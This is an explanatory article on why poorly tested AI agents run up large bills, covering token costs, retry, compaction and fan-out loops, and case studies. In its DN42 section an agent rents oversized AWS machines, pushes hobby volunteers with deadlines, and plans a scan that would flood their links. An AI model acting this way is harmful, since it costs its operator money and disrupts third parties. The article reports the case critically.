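# Poorly tested AI agents on real systems: runaway compute bills, other damage, and why training environments exist

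## What is an agent, and what does it mean to try one out on a real system?

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through software tools, reads the result and chooses again, until it stops or someone stops it. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent can edit files, send emails, query a database or rent computers for hours while nobody watches.

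Programmers took up agents first, but use has spread quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied usage data from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Weekly active users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and more than a tenth of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. By May, about a quarter of sampled individual users had at least once given it a task estimated to take a person more than eight hours, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

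Some of this work happens in production, the live system that real users, data and money depend on. When someone tries out an agent there, its mistakes take effect immediately.

### Inside the loop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in the documentation for its agent software. A programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. Tests are short programs that check whether another program behaves correctly. The agent software sends the request to the model, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call to run the tests. The software runs them on the programmer's machine, gets three failures, adds that output to the text so far and calls the model again. The model replies with a tool call to read two files. The software adds their contents and calls the model a third time, and the model replies with an edit and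 a request to rerun the tests. All three now pass. On the fourth call, the model replies with a sentence of ordinary text and no tool call, which ends the loop.

This design doesn't fix the number of steps. A quick question might take two or three calls to the model, and a larger job might take dozens. Unless the operator sets a limit, Anthropic's software keeps going until the model finishes. According to the documentation, this is fine for a narrow task but can run long on a request like "improve this codebase". The amount of text sent to the model also grows. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that OpenAI's software sends the record of earlier steps with every new call. All the text sent at one step is the model's context, and after a few hours of work, most of it is usually this record.

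The model only produces text. Other software turns that text into actions, and outside services carry out the agent's requests because it holds credentials. These are passwords, or long secret strings called keys, that a service accepts as proof that a request comes from the account holder. Because the service checks only the key, an agent whose database key permits deletion can delete data even when its task doesn't call for it.

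*Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a customer's post on Google's developer forum, describes how much can be spent with a single key. The key had no restriction on which Google services it could open. Automated traffic, apparently unconnected with the customer's real users, used it to send requests to Google's Gemini models and ran up more than €54,000 in charges. The account comes only from the customer, and no agent of the customer's was at fault, but an agent with an unrestricted key could spend just as much.

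Operators can limit what an agent may do. Anthropic's software lets them block a tool, approve it in advance or have the agent ask a person each time. Codex runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox, an isolated computer space meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. But Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only the tool Codex provides, so tools the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

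### Two meters

An agent at work can run up two bills at once, usually with two different companies.

The model's provider charges by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a call with 50,000 tokens of context and a 1,000-token reply costs 44 cents. Text that the provider has kept from an earlier call costs only 20 cents per million tokens, so the same call would cost about 5 cents if the provider had kept all of its context.

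The other meter belongs to the cloud provider, which rents out machines, storage and network traffic. Google's Cloud Run, for instance, runs a customer's program on more machines as demand rises, and Google's *Serve dynamic content and host microservices with Cloud Run* lists charges for the processor time, memory and networking that the program uses. Databases often charge for each read and write. The two meters are largely independent. An agent can use almost no tokens to write a three-line command that starts a thousand machines, and those machines may go on costing money long after the agent has finished its task.

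Both meters tend to report late. Anthropic's software can check an agent's spending against a limit only after each response arrives, because the token count comes with the response, so the response that crosses the limit is still billed. That delay is short, but cloud charges can take hours to appear. In the forum case, the customer reacted when costs stood at about €28,000, and the total still nearly doubled as late charges came in.

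### Who learns from a trial?

People who talk about agents "learning by trial in production" can mean three quite different things, and it's easy to slide between them.

One way to learn from live use is retraining, in which the model's developer uses records of that use to adjust the model, so that it behaves differently in later tasks. Another is to leave the model as it was and change the agent's instructions, tools or permissions after working out why it failed on a live system. An agent can also experiment within a single task, trying a command, getting an error and trying something else. This happens all the time and is a large part of what makes agents useful, but it doesn't change the model, and whatever the agent found out is lost to the next task unless someone saves it.

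How an agent comes to overspend and whether it can keep to a budget by itself are mainly questions about experiment within a task, since every further attempt costs money. The record of large bills and deleted data is about developers who discovered faults from live failures, and the questions of which spending limits hold and who pays for the damage also concern those failures. Retraining matters for training environments, which are controlled copies of real systems where a model can fail many times at only the developer's expense. Developers also use these copies to look for faults before release.

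### What "poorly tested" means

Almost every agent gets some testing before release, but it is still poorly tested if nobody has tried it on the task it will actually get. For example, a company might watch an agent summarise invoices for a month and then let it pay them. An agent is also poorly tested if nobody has tried it under failure, such as when a website that always answered in the demonstration times out, or a file arrives with half its rows missing. The same is true if the agent had weaker permissions in the trials than it will have in production. A thousand clean runs with a key that can only read data are little evidence of what the agent will do with a key that can delete it.

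Ordinary software had the same gaps long before there were agents. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, describes in detail what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

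Knight's program took each customer's order and, where necessary, split it into smaller ones. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was meant to stop this function once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When orders with that switch arrived on 1 August, the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. The result was 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

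Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff could see on a monitoring screen that a huge position was building up, but the screen was not connected to anything that could halt the orders. Staff then tried to repair the live system by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off the old function there as well.

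Knight had not tested the old function after changing it, had no procedure for stopping the program when it malfunctioned, and had let it send orders without a firm-wide limit that could block them. The SEC thought a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the whole event. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013). It was the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

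A cloud bill from March 2020 is closer to what happens with agents, though the evidence is thinner. *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours* is an account by the founder of Milkie Way, a small start-up. The team wanted to try out Cloud Run with a program that collected material from web pages. Each running copy opened a page and sent the links it found to further copies as new jobs. The code had no stopping rule, so when a page linked back to an earlier one, the program processed the earlier page again. The founder had left the maximum number of copies at Google's default of 1,000 and had set a $7 budget, which turned out to send a notice without limiting spending.

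The next day the founder found several emails from Google and a bill of about $5,000. Five minutes later the bill was $15,000, and after two hours it stopped just under $72,000. Billing figures ran about a day behind, so much of that increase was presumably from earlier usage. The database's dashboard still showed 42,000 reads and writes for the month, when there had actually been 116 billion reads. Google eventually waived the charge.

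*How a Start-Up Received a $75,000 Bill for 2 Hours* (Brown, 2021) gives much the same account, apparently taken from the founder, so it is hardly independent confirmation. The figures are consistent, however. At Google's price of 6 cents per 100,000 reads, 116 billion reads cost $69,600, and at the peak rate the founder gives, about a billion a minute, they would take just under two hours. The case is a useful precedent because the start-up was running a test on a live, metered account, with permission to start a thousand copies of a program that nobody had yet seen finish.

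### What agents add

In both cases, the fault was already in the code. A careful reader could have noticed that the start-up's program had no stopping rule, and the SEC thought a retest in 2005 could have exposed Knight's missing counter. But an agent's course of action is not set down anywhere beforehand, because the agent works it out as it goes.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, where programmers set the steps in advance, from agents, where the model directs its own steps. It recommends agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict how many steps are necessary or code the path in advance. That also makes it impossible to list beforehand the ways an agent might go wrong. Testers can run the agent many times and see what it does, which will reveal common faults sooner than rare ones. Anthropic warns that autonomy brings higher costs and errors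 that can compound, and advises extensive testing in sandboxes.

An agent also responds to errors differently from a simple script, which often halts when a system rejects its command. When Anthropic's software rejects a tool call, the model receives the rejection as a result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The new approach is usually what the operator wanted, but sometimes it is one that nobody tested, on a system that nobody expected the agent to touch.

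An operator may be unable to list an agent's faults in advance, but already knows its permissions and can limit them, including which tools and keys it can use and how many machines it can run. Knight could have set a firm-wide limit that refused further orders without foreseeing a misplaced counter. The start-up's founder estimated that setting the maximum number of copies to two instead of 1,000 would have made the bill 500 times smaller, and that setting would have worked just as well against an unforeseen bug.

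## How does an agent come to spend far more than anyone intended?

Large bills usually start with a small action that repeats. An agent keeps retrying a command that can't work, checks every few seconds whether a job has finished, or starts helpers that start their own helpers. Each action costs a few cents, and unless somebody has built in a limit, nothing checks the running total against what the task is worth.

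Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* lists the three quantities that drive the token bill: how much text ends up in the context, how many steps it stays there, and how many contexts are open at once. The cost of rented machines adds up differently and is covered later.

### Paying to read the same text again

Growing context makes every other fault more expensive, so it's worth working out first. Suppose the first call to the model contains c tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each step adds d tokens to the record. Step k then sends c + (k − 1)d tokens. Over n steps the additions come to d(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)), so at a price of p per token the total cost is

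p[nc + dn(n − 1)/2]

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the second grows with the square of that number and soon becomes much larger. With c = 10,000, d = 2,000 and an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, a run of 200 steps sends 41.8 million tokens and costs about $125. A run of 400 steps sends 163.6 million and costs about $491. The longer run contains only 808,000 tokens of distinct text, so the operator pays for each of them about 200 times on average.

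These inputs are realistic. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) or Codex for their ordinary work. When the context grew, it grew by about 1,700 tokens a step in Claude Code and 1,800 in Codex. Some sessions also ran for several hundred steps. Ten percent had at least 135 steps that followed a tool's result rather than a message from a person, and 1% had at least 1,107.

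Two things lower the cost. The first is caching, where the provider stores text from one call and charges less to reread it in later calls. Storing the text costs somewhat more than ordinary input. At the prices Zhu and colleagues list for a mid-range Claude model ($3 per million tokens normally, $3.75 to store and $0.30 to reread), the 200-step run costs about $14 and the 400-step run about $52. Caching therefore saves roughly 90%, but doubling the length of the run still nearly quadruples the cost.

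The other is context compression, which programmers usually call compaction. When the context nears its limit, the agent software has the model summarise the record, then replaces the record with the summary. If the agent in the example compresses its context back to 10,000 tokens every 100 steps, each block of 100 steps costs the same, so the total cost grows in proportion to the length of the run.

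| Input cost of a run | 200 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither caching nor compression | $125 | $491 |
| Compression every 100 steps | $65 | $131 |
| Caching | $14 | $52 |
| Both | $8 | $16 |

(The table leaves out the model's replies and the cost of writing the summaries, which are both small here.)

*ACEM* (2026) cites tests across three providers in which caching cut the cost of agents' work by 41–80%. Replies get no discount, and the cache only helps when a new call begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. According to Anthropic, users pay full price for the whole conversation again if they switch models mid-session or leave the session idle too long. The default limit is five minutes for programmers paying by the token and an hour for subscribers. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the cache supplied 95.7% of the input, but rereading it still made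 up 59.5% of the cost. The model's replies made up 11.2%.

Compression is also uncommon, occurring in 4.4% of Claude Code sessions and 17.4% of Codex sessions according to TraceLab's website, which has more recent counts. This is partly because some models now accept very long contexts. A model with room for a million tokens could finish all 400 steps of the example without triggering compression, so a larger context removes what used to be an accidental limit on spending.

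Cutting the text an agent reads can increase its cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and reread it.

All of this happens even when nothing has gone wrong. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the median session cost $0.61, the average was $9.70, and the most expensive 1% cost $178 or more. These are list prices, and subscribers would have paid different amounts. The developers were a research group recording its own work, so the exact figures may not carry over to other users, though I'd expect their costs to be similarly skewed. Faults add more steps, and each added step is expensive when the context is long.

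### Retrying what can't succeed

Agents normally retry after an error. This turns into a loop when nothing limits the number of retries and either the agent can't change the cause of the error or each attempt recreates the problem. Every failed attempt also stays in the context, so the fiftieth costs more than the first.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects public reports of overspending by agents, and its accompanying data set, *token budgets catalog*, describes each one. Two concern aider, an open-source coding tool. In September 2024 a loop quickly cost one user $13.55, and the developer fixed it the same day. Two months later another user reported spending $83 in a day after the model's provider began refusing requests for exceeding a rate limit, a cap on how much a customer may send per minute. A third person described a message that was 114,000 tokens when first sent and 915,000 after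 retries. Aider's maintainer treated this as a display error, and the report closed without a fix, so it's unclear how much of the growth was real.

Some loops come from two sensible features that don't work together. In a December 2025 report about deepagentsjs, a toolkit for building agents, the software moved large tool results from the context into files to keep the context short. When the agent opened a file to see the result, that produced another large tool result, which the software also moved into a file.

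A milder version of the same behaviour is common. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, gave 500 real programming problems to agents built on eight different models and ran each problem four times. On average, the most expensive run of a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Success rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, while the agents in the more expensive runs repeatedly opened and edited the same files.

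The models also generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5, but about two million for Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise when a task is beyond them. The models they tested are now a generation or more old, and newer ones may be better at stopping when they can't solve a problem. But the gap between GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 means that a budget based on one model's token use could be badly wrong for another.

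Users don't always notice a loop in time to stop it. In *Antigravity went into a loop and wasted all the tokens I bought*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer describes noticing only when nearly all of the extra credit was gone. A second customer replied that the agent had kept repeating "Done" until the customer pressed the stop button, and had used up a week's allowance.

### Paying to wait

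Agents spend a lot of time waiting for a build, a test run or another agent. With notification, the agent ends its turn and the software resumes it with a single message when the job is done. Polling, in which the agent checks repeatedly, costs more because each check is a full call to the model with the entire context attached, even when the job is still running.

*Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, published in September 2026 by the small software firm Relux Works, traces one case through Codex's source code. An agent was waiting for other agents it had started. A setting called goal mode restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn ended, and it counted the agent as waiting only if the model had checked on a live process. Codex had a tool for pausing, but by default only one model could use it, and the firm was using a different one. In 48 minutes the software restarted the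 model 173 times, and each time the model reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens. The restarts ended when the provider refused more requests.

The firm then checked its records for July to September and found that the 52 sessions using goal mode, out of 3,808, accounted for half of all input tokens. An hour of waiting used between 83 million and 188 million tokens, when the firm thinks half a million could have been enough. Nearly all of those tokens came from the cache. At 30 cents per million, they would have cost $25 to $56 an hour, but the firm had a subscription, so it lost its weekly allowance instead. Anyone can check the explanation against Codex's public code, but the usage figures are harder to check because the firm hasn't released its logs.

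Checking less often doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose an agent with 400,000 tokens of context checks every ten minutes whether a task has finished, but the cache expires after five. Each check costs the full $1.20 at the illustrative price instead of 12 cents, or about $173 a day. Anthropic advises users to run such timed checks from a fresh session, where there is little context to resend.

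### When compression restarts the work

Compression normally leaves a short summary and plenty of room. If the summary is still too long, or the software miscounts the space, the context soon fills up and the software compresses it again. Each compression requires reading a nearly full context. Afterward, the agent has only what the summary kept, so it may lose its place and reread files.

Khan's data include two reports of this in Claude Code. In one, from October 2025, a user spent $235 in four days before Anthropic fixed the fault. According to the other, from August, the software reset the free space to 4–6% after a compression, so it soon compressed again. The log in the August report includes references to at least ten similar reports from the same year.

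The most extreme account is a user's post on OpenAI's forum, titled *GPT-5.6*, about a batch of image-generation jobs that Codex ran on 29 July 2026. From Codex's logs, the user counted about 25,660 model calls in less than a day and no finished images. One session started 76 times over 29 hours. Codex compressed contexts 399 times that day, and several sessions did so 13 or 14 times within a single minute. The user concluded that the program was stuck in a cycle of compressing and restarting, and asked whether it had any way to stop a session that had made thousands of calls without producing anything.

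This account is one user's reading of logs that others haven't seen, and the post contains no diagnosis from OpenAI. The user does correct a figure that made the story sound worse: a first version described 9.31 billion tokens as "billed tokens", but 97.9% of them were cached text that the software had sent repeatedly. The logs recorded no login, quota or rate-limit error. If that's right, a monitor that watched only for error messages would have missed the whole episode, but one that compared calls with finished images could have caught it within the hour.

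### Agents that start agents

An agent can hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which has its own context and returns only its answer. Often this saves money. A sub-agent can read a long log and report two lines, and the log never enters the main context to be resent at every later step. The danger is fan-out, the multiplication that follows when sub-agents can start sub-agents too. If every agent starts b others, and this continues down to depth m, the total number of agents is

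1 + b + b² + … + b^m = (b^(m+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

With b = 5 and m = 4, that makes 781 agents, 625 of them on the bottom level. Stopping one level earlier would reduce the total to 156. Keeping the same depth but letting each agent start four others instead of five would reduce it to 341, so in this example cutting one level removes more agents.

On the earlier assumptions, an agent that runs for 20 steps costs $1.74 without caching. Running 781 of them costs about $1,360, or about $265 if each makes full use of its own cache. Sharing a cache between agents is harder because, as *Spine* (2026) explains, ordinary caching can't reuse a document that comes after different opening text. Sub-agents with different instructions may therefore each add the cost of processing the same file.

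The formula doesn't apply when b = 1, but delegation can still run away when each agent starts only one sub-agent. *LCM* (2026) describes an agent that passes its whole task to a sub-agent, which passes it on to another, and so on, while none of the agents does any work. To prevent this, *LCM* requires each sub-agent to state which part of the work it is handing over and which part it will keep. Its developers saw no runaway delegation in their tests. Other software limits the depth of the chain. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found one that removes the tools for starting sub-agents once the chain reaches a set depth.

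Most documented cases of fan-out are much smaller than the formula would allow. In one entry in Khan's data, the open-source agent OpenClaw made 123 calls to one of Anthropic's more expensive models in 16 minutes, for a bill of $4.85. In a much larger case, described in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, rulestack reports that a single request ran for 23 hours in November 2026, and that 22 long-lived helper agents used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens. If the cache had supplied all the tokens at 30 cents per million, they would have cost about $1,070. The number of agents was modest, and the expense presumably came from keeping them open for so long while their contexts grew.

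The number of tokens a sub-agent uses also depends on the context it starts with. A Codex user describes, in a post called *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, leaving an agent to work overnight in an old session with a long history and finding 4% of the usage allowance left in the morning. Another computer in the household, with the same set-up, had done similar work from a new session. The first computer had started 360 sub-agents and the second 352, but the first had used 2.6 times as many tokens. The user attributed this to each sub-agent starting with a copy of the parent's history. Someone who replied had used Codex to search its own source code and found a default setting that passes on the parent's conversation without its reasoning and tool records.

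The two computers were doing similar jobs, but the comparison wasn't controlled, so I wouldn't rely on the exact ratio. The mechanism still fits the cost formula, because copying the history raises c for every sub-agent. Without caching, a 20-step run that starts with 210,000 tokens costs $13.74, nearly eight times as much as one that starts with 10,000. Claude Code instead starts a sub-agent without the parent's conversation, though Anthropic says the sub-agent sometimes has to reread what the parent has already read.

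### Renting machines

The cost of rented machines is the number of machines times the hourly price times the hours they stay on, and an agent may get any of these wrong. It may choose a machine far larger than the job needs because the task doesn't include prices. It may request a machine, get a time-out error while the provider is still setting it up, and repeat the request, ending up with two. If the agent's record of its work is then compressed and the first machine is left out, the agent no longer has any reason to turn that machine off.

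Suppose this happens on a Friday evening, and the agent ends up with four machines that each cost $5 an hour. By Monday morning, 60 hours later, the machines have cost $1,200, while the tokens for the four requests cost a few cents.

This mechanism is poorly documented, at least outside the few cases that became news. Logan Kelly of Waxell, which sells software for controlling agents, points out on the company's blog that in one of those cases, involving the hobbyist network DN42, the bill was for Amazon cloud machines that the agent had set up through its tools. A limit on spending with the model's provider would not have covered them. Waxell has an interest in this point, but it follows directly from the fact that the cloud machines and the model are billed separately.

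### How often does each mechanism occur?

Nobody knows how agents come to spend so much, but Khan's catalogue is the most systematic attempt so far to sort the reports. It draws on the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects, where users report faults. Each project had at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) and either a setting for budgets, costs or token limits or a report of runaway spending. Khan searched the trackers for terms such as "infinite loop" and "budget", and included 110 of 167 candidate reports from 2023 to April 2026.

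Khan counts 63 of these as confirmed overruns, in which a user described an actual loss or excess use. Another 28 are gaps that a project's developers acknowledged, 14 are requests for a budget feature, and 5 are borderline. The paper sorts all 110 entries into eight groups by cause.

| Cause | Entries | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Missing or wrong cost figures | 22 | 9 |
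| Context growth | 13 | 7 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget setting | 12 | 6 |
| Fan-out | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently ignored | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media inflating the input | 6 | 2 |

Some of these groups describe why spending goes unnoticed more than what causes it. In one of the 22 entries on cost figures, LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, showed a cost of $0.012 for work that had cost about $0.05. In an entry in the media group, another program had inserted an image as text, which came to about 254,000 tokens.

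Khan had a second person label the reports without seeing the original labels. For four basic labels (a fixed fault, an unfixed fault, a developer's acknowledgement and a feature request), their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the two fault labels cover 82 entries, not 63, and Khan describes the division into 63, 28, 14 and 5 as a separate editorial grouping. The high agreement therefore supports the figure of 63 in the paper's title only indirectly.

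For the eight causes, kappa was only 0.44. The paper is inconsistent about this figure, because the same section states that no second person coded the causes. Khan calls the grouping exploratory, and many reports fit more than one group. The compression loops in Claude Code, for example, count as retry loops. Other placements are odd. A request to log token use is listed under growth in stored data, though missing cost figures seems the obvious group. It seems safe to say that retry loops are common among the reports, but not that they are twice as common as context growth.

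The catalogue doesn't measure how often agents overspend, because Khan searched projects that were likely to have such failures. As a partial check, Khan examined 20 popular projects chosen without budget-related search terms and found qualifying reports in 12. The catalogue's main causes also appeared there. Only one person coded this sample, and many entries are based on a title and first comment, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to the original 21 projects.

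Khan also found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is partly a result of the method, because a developer who catches a runaway loop before release has no reason to file a public complaint about it. Developers often learned of a fault from someone's bill and then fixed it within a day or two, so the repairs tended to be easy.

Most of those bills were small. Many entries give no sum, and the sums quoted above range from a few dollars to a few hundred. The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150, which a user of danswer, an open-source search assistant, reported spending over a few days in 2024. That is far below the sums in press reports about runaway agents. Khan's sources may not include the worst cases, since a company that loses a lot of money has little reason to describe it on a public issue tracker, and closed commercial products don't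 appear in the catalogue.

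## What are the largest unintended bills on record, and how good is the evidence?

The largest reported bill is half a billion dollars in a month, and the evidence for it is one sentence from an unnamed consultant. The best-documented bill that an agent ran up by itself is $6,531. Stories of $50,000 and $78,000 bills are hard to trace to anyone who saw an invoice.

### The agent that tried to scan DN42

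Volunteers run the DN42 network as a hobby, to practise the routing methods that internet providers use. Lan Tian (2026), a network engineer who takes part, describes one unusual applicant to the network in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

On 9 May 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 posted a request on the site that hosts the registry for the DN42 network. The poster said it was an AI agent whose user wanted it to join and index the network. It asked the administrators to register it because its instructions didn't let it write code in shared repositories. It also gave them a deadline of the following week, when its key for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, would expire. The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission.

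The owner agreed, and later that day the agent submitted a formal proposal. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post that its writer drafted from Lan Tian's account with AI help, reports that the agent planned to contact every address in the block fd00::/8 once an hour, at a combined 100 gigabits per second. The agent had rented five large AWS machines for this, and justified using such powerful equipment by saying that fast scans would be "unobtrusive".

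Scans are fairly common on DN42. Lan Tian explains that people usually announce them on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep the rate of requests reasonable. But many members connect through small rented machines with links of between 100 megabits and 1 gigabit per second, so the planned traffic could have knocked them off the network every hour. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, members estimated that a machine costing $5 a month would have been enough for the job.

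The agent urged the volunteers to hurry, repeatedly reminding them that its machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". Instead, Lan Tian writes, the chat channel's members silently agreed to waste the agent's tokens and AWS money. They asked it to calculate how long its scan would take and to set up an opt-out. The agent built a web page that listed each participant's "Network Color and Happiness Level". One member sent it to a tarpit, a site full of generated nonsense meant to clog AI systems, but the agent replied that the page contained only random words.

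After about 24 hours, the operator noticed charges on a credit card and stopped the agent. About an hour later, according to Kelly, an email to the DN42 mailing list gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and asked for donations in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. The members refused. The operator later reported that AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894.

The operator also attributed the bill to the agent repeatedly deploying the same CloudFormation template, a file that lists machines and services for AWS to set up together. Each deployment created another set of machines, load balancers to spread traffic between them, and small programs that AWS runs on demand.

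### Does the DN42 bill add up?

A bill of $6,531.30 over 24 hours averages about $272 an hour. The real rate must have been somewhat higher, because the agent rented its machines only after its first request to the volunteers.

The five machines were type m8g.12xlarge, which has 48 virtual processors. Vantage's *m8g.48xlarge*, a page on a price-comparison site, lists a machine with four times the processors and memory at $8.617 an hour. At a quarter of that price each, the five smaller machines would cost $10.77 an hour, or about $259 for the day, which is 4% of the bill. Price differences between regions are far too small to account for the rest.

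Duplicate machines could explain the difference, but at $2.15 an hour each, the full sum pays for about 126 machines running for a whole day, or 25 sets of the original five. If the duplicates accumulated steadily from nothing, there would have been about 50 sets by the end of the day. One annoyed member of the network complained about agents "spinning up 30 aws servers", which may have been a figure of speech. Thirty machines would have cost about $1,550 for the day.

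AWS also limits how much each account can rent. 126 of these machines have about 6,000 virtual processors, far more than a new account can use by default. Either the operator's account had an unusually high limit, or much of the bill was for something else.

Outgoing traffic is one possible explanation for the rest of the bill, because cloud companies charge for data that leaves their networks. Lan Tian's post has a section headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress means outgoing data). At an illustrative price of 9 cents per gigabyte, about 70,000 gigabytes would account for all the charges beyond those for the original five machines. AWS lists a network speed of 22.5 gigabits per second for each machine, so five machines running at half that speed could send this much data in under three hours. The scan can't have produced this traffic, because the operator was still asking the volunteers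 to accept the proposal after shutting the agent down.

At the listed price, the five machines in the proposal would have cost far less than the amount billed, which fits part of the operator's explanation. Only an itemised invoice could establish how much of the money went on duplicates. If the volunteers did run up the traffic charges, they also caused some of the loss.

### A scan that no budget could cover

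The money could never have bought what the agent proposed. IPv6, the current version of the internet's addressing system, uses 128-bit addresses. The "/8" in fd00::/8 means that the first 8 bits are fixed, which leaves 120 free, so the block contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶.

Suppose the agent sends each address a single message of 64 bytes (512 bits). At 100 gigabits per second, it can send about 195 million of these each second. The time for one complete scan is then

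1.3 × 10³⁶ ÷ (1.95 × 10⁸ per second) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁷ seconds

or about 2 × 10²⁰ years, roughly 16 billion times the age of the universe. Even a block of 2⁶⁴ addresses, the usual size for a single local network, would take about 3,000 years. One of the volunteers made a rough estimate in the chat and got a figure on the order of a thousand.

Using more machines would shorten the scan but not make it cheaper, since twice as many machines running for half as long cost the same. At the list price above, one pass over the block would cost about 2 × 10²⁵ dollars, more than a hundred billion times the world's annual economic output. Nearly all of the addresses are unused, so a workable index would start from the registry and the routing tables, which list the networks that exist. One volunteer had pointed to these on the first morning.

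The agent therefore did not do a calculation that takes a few lines before it started spending. It probably could have done it if its operator had asked. The volunteers asked only after the machines were already running.

### How much of the DN42 story is certain?

DN42 is the best-documented case, mainly because many members saw the requests and talked to the agent, and Lan Tian published the chat logs within days. The post is not neutral, since Lan Tian was one of the people whose time the agent was wasting, and it includes a note that some chats were edited for length and layout.

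The evidence for the charges is much weaker. Kelly found that the original request and the email about the bill were either behind a login or missing from the public archive. The operator, whom nobody has identified, is the source for the bill, the reduction and the explanation. Lan Tian's post gives the total as $6,531.30 in one place and $6,531.10 in another, though that looks like a slip.

Someone asking strangers for donations also has a reason to exaggerate. On the first morning, one member thought the request didn't read like an agent's work and that the talk of a deadline sounded like a scam. A reader on the forum Hacker News later wondered whether the affair was performance art. But the operator volunteered that AWS had cut the bill by 71%, which an impostor hoping for donations would have had no reason to mention.

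An agent probably ran up a bill of several thousand dollars, though the exact sum is uncertain. "Bankrupted" is a joke in a headline, and there's no sign that the operator went bankrupt. InfoQ, Kelly and the AI-assisted blog post all rely on Lan Tian for the figures, so their agreement doesn't corroborate them.

### Half a billion dollars in a month

An AI consultant told Axios that a client had recently spent half a billion dollars in a single month after failing to set usage limits on its employees' Claude licences. The claim appears in one sentence of *AI sticker shock hits corporate America*, a May 2026 article about companies having second thoughts about the cost of AI.

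Axios named neither the consultant nor the client, and the consultant may not have seen the invoice. The sentence also describes a company whose employees were all free to use a paid service, and nothing in it suggests that a single agent went out of control. It would still count as runaway spending if nobody at the company had decided to spend that much, but it is a different kind of failure from DN42, since the bill could have built up without any one employee's use looking alarming.

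One way to test the sum is to compare it with Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at more than $47 billion. A run rate projects a full year's revenue from current revenue, typically by multiplying the latest month by 12. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, argues that the figure is reliable because the company gave it to investors who had just put in $65 billion, and lying to them would be securities fraud.

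A run rate of $47 billion is about $3.9 billion a month, so the unnamed client would have supplied about 13% of that month's revenue. But Axios's source said only that this happened "recently", and Anthropic was growing so fast that the percentage depends on which month it was.

| Anthropic's announcement | Run rate | Revenue per month | $500 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | $1.2 billion | 43% |
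| 6 April 2026 | $30 billion | $2.5 billion | 20% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | $3.9 billion | 13% |

It is very hard to believe that a single customer accounted for 43% of the revenue. A 13% share is possible, but one company's unintended spending would still be a noticeable part of the growth Anthropic was reporting to investors.

The cost per employee also casts doubt on the figure. At a company with 100,000 employees, $500 million comes to $5,000 each. The coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded cost $9.70 on average, so every employee, including those who never write code, would have needed about 25 such sessions per working day. One technology chief told Axios that employees were using AI models to check the weather, but such a question normally costs cents at most. If the figure is right, most of the spending must have come from very large numbers of agents or automated jobs.

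Only a few employers are big enough to spend this much by accident, and they usually have staff who check large invoices. The client may have paid for several months at once, or the consultant may have repeated a figure that had been exaggerated as people passed it on. Both explanations are guesses, but either is more plausible than the claim as stated.

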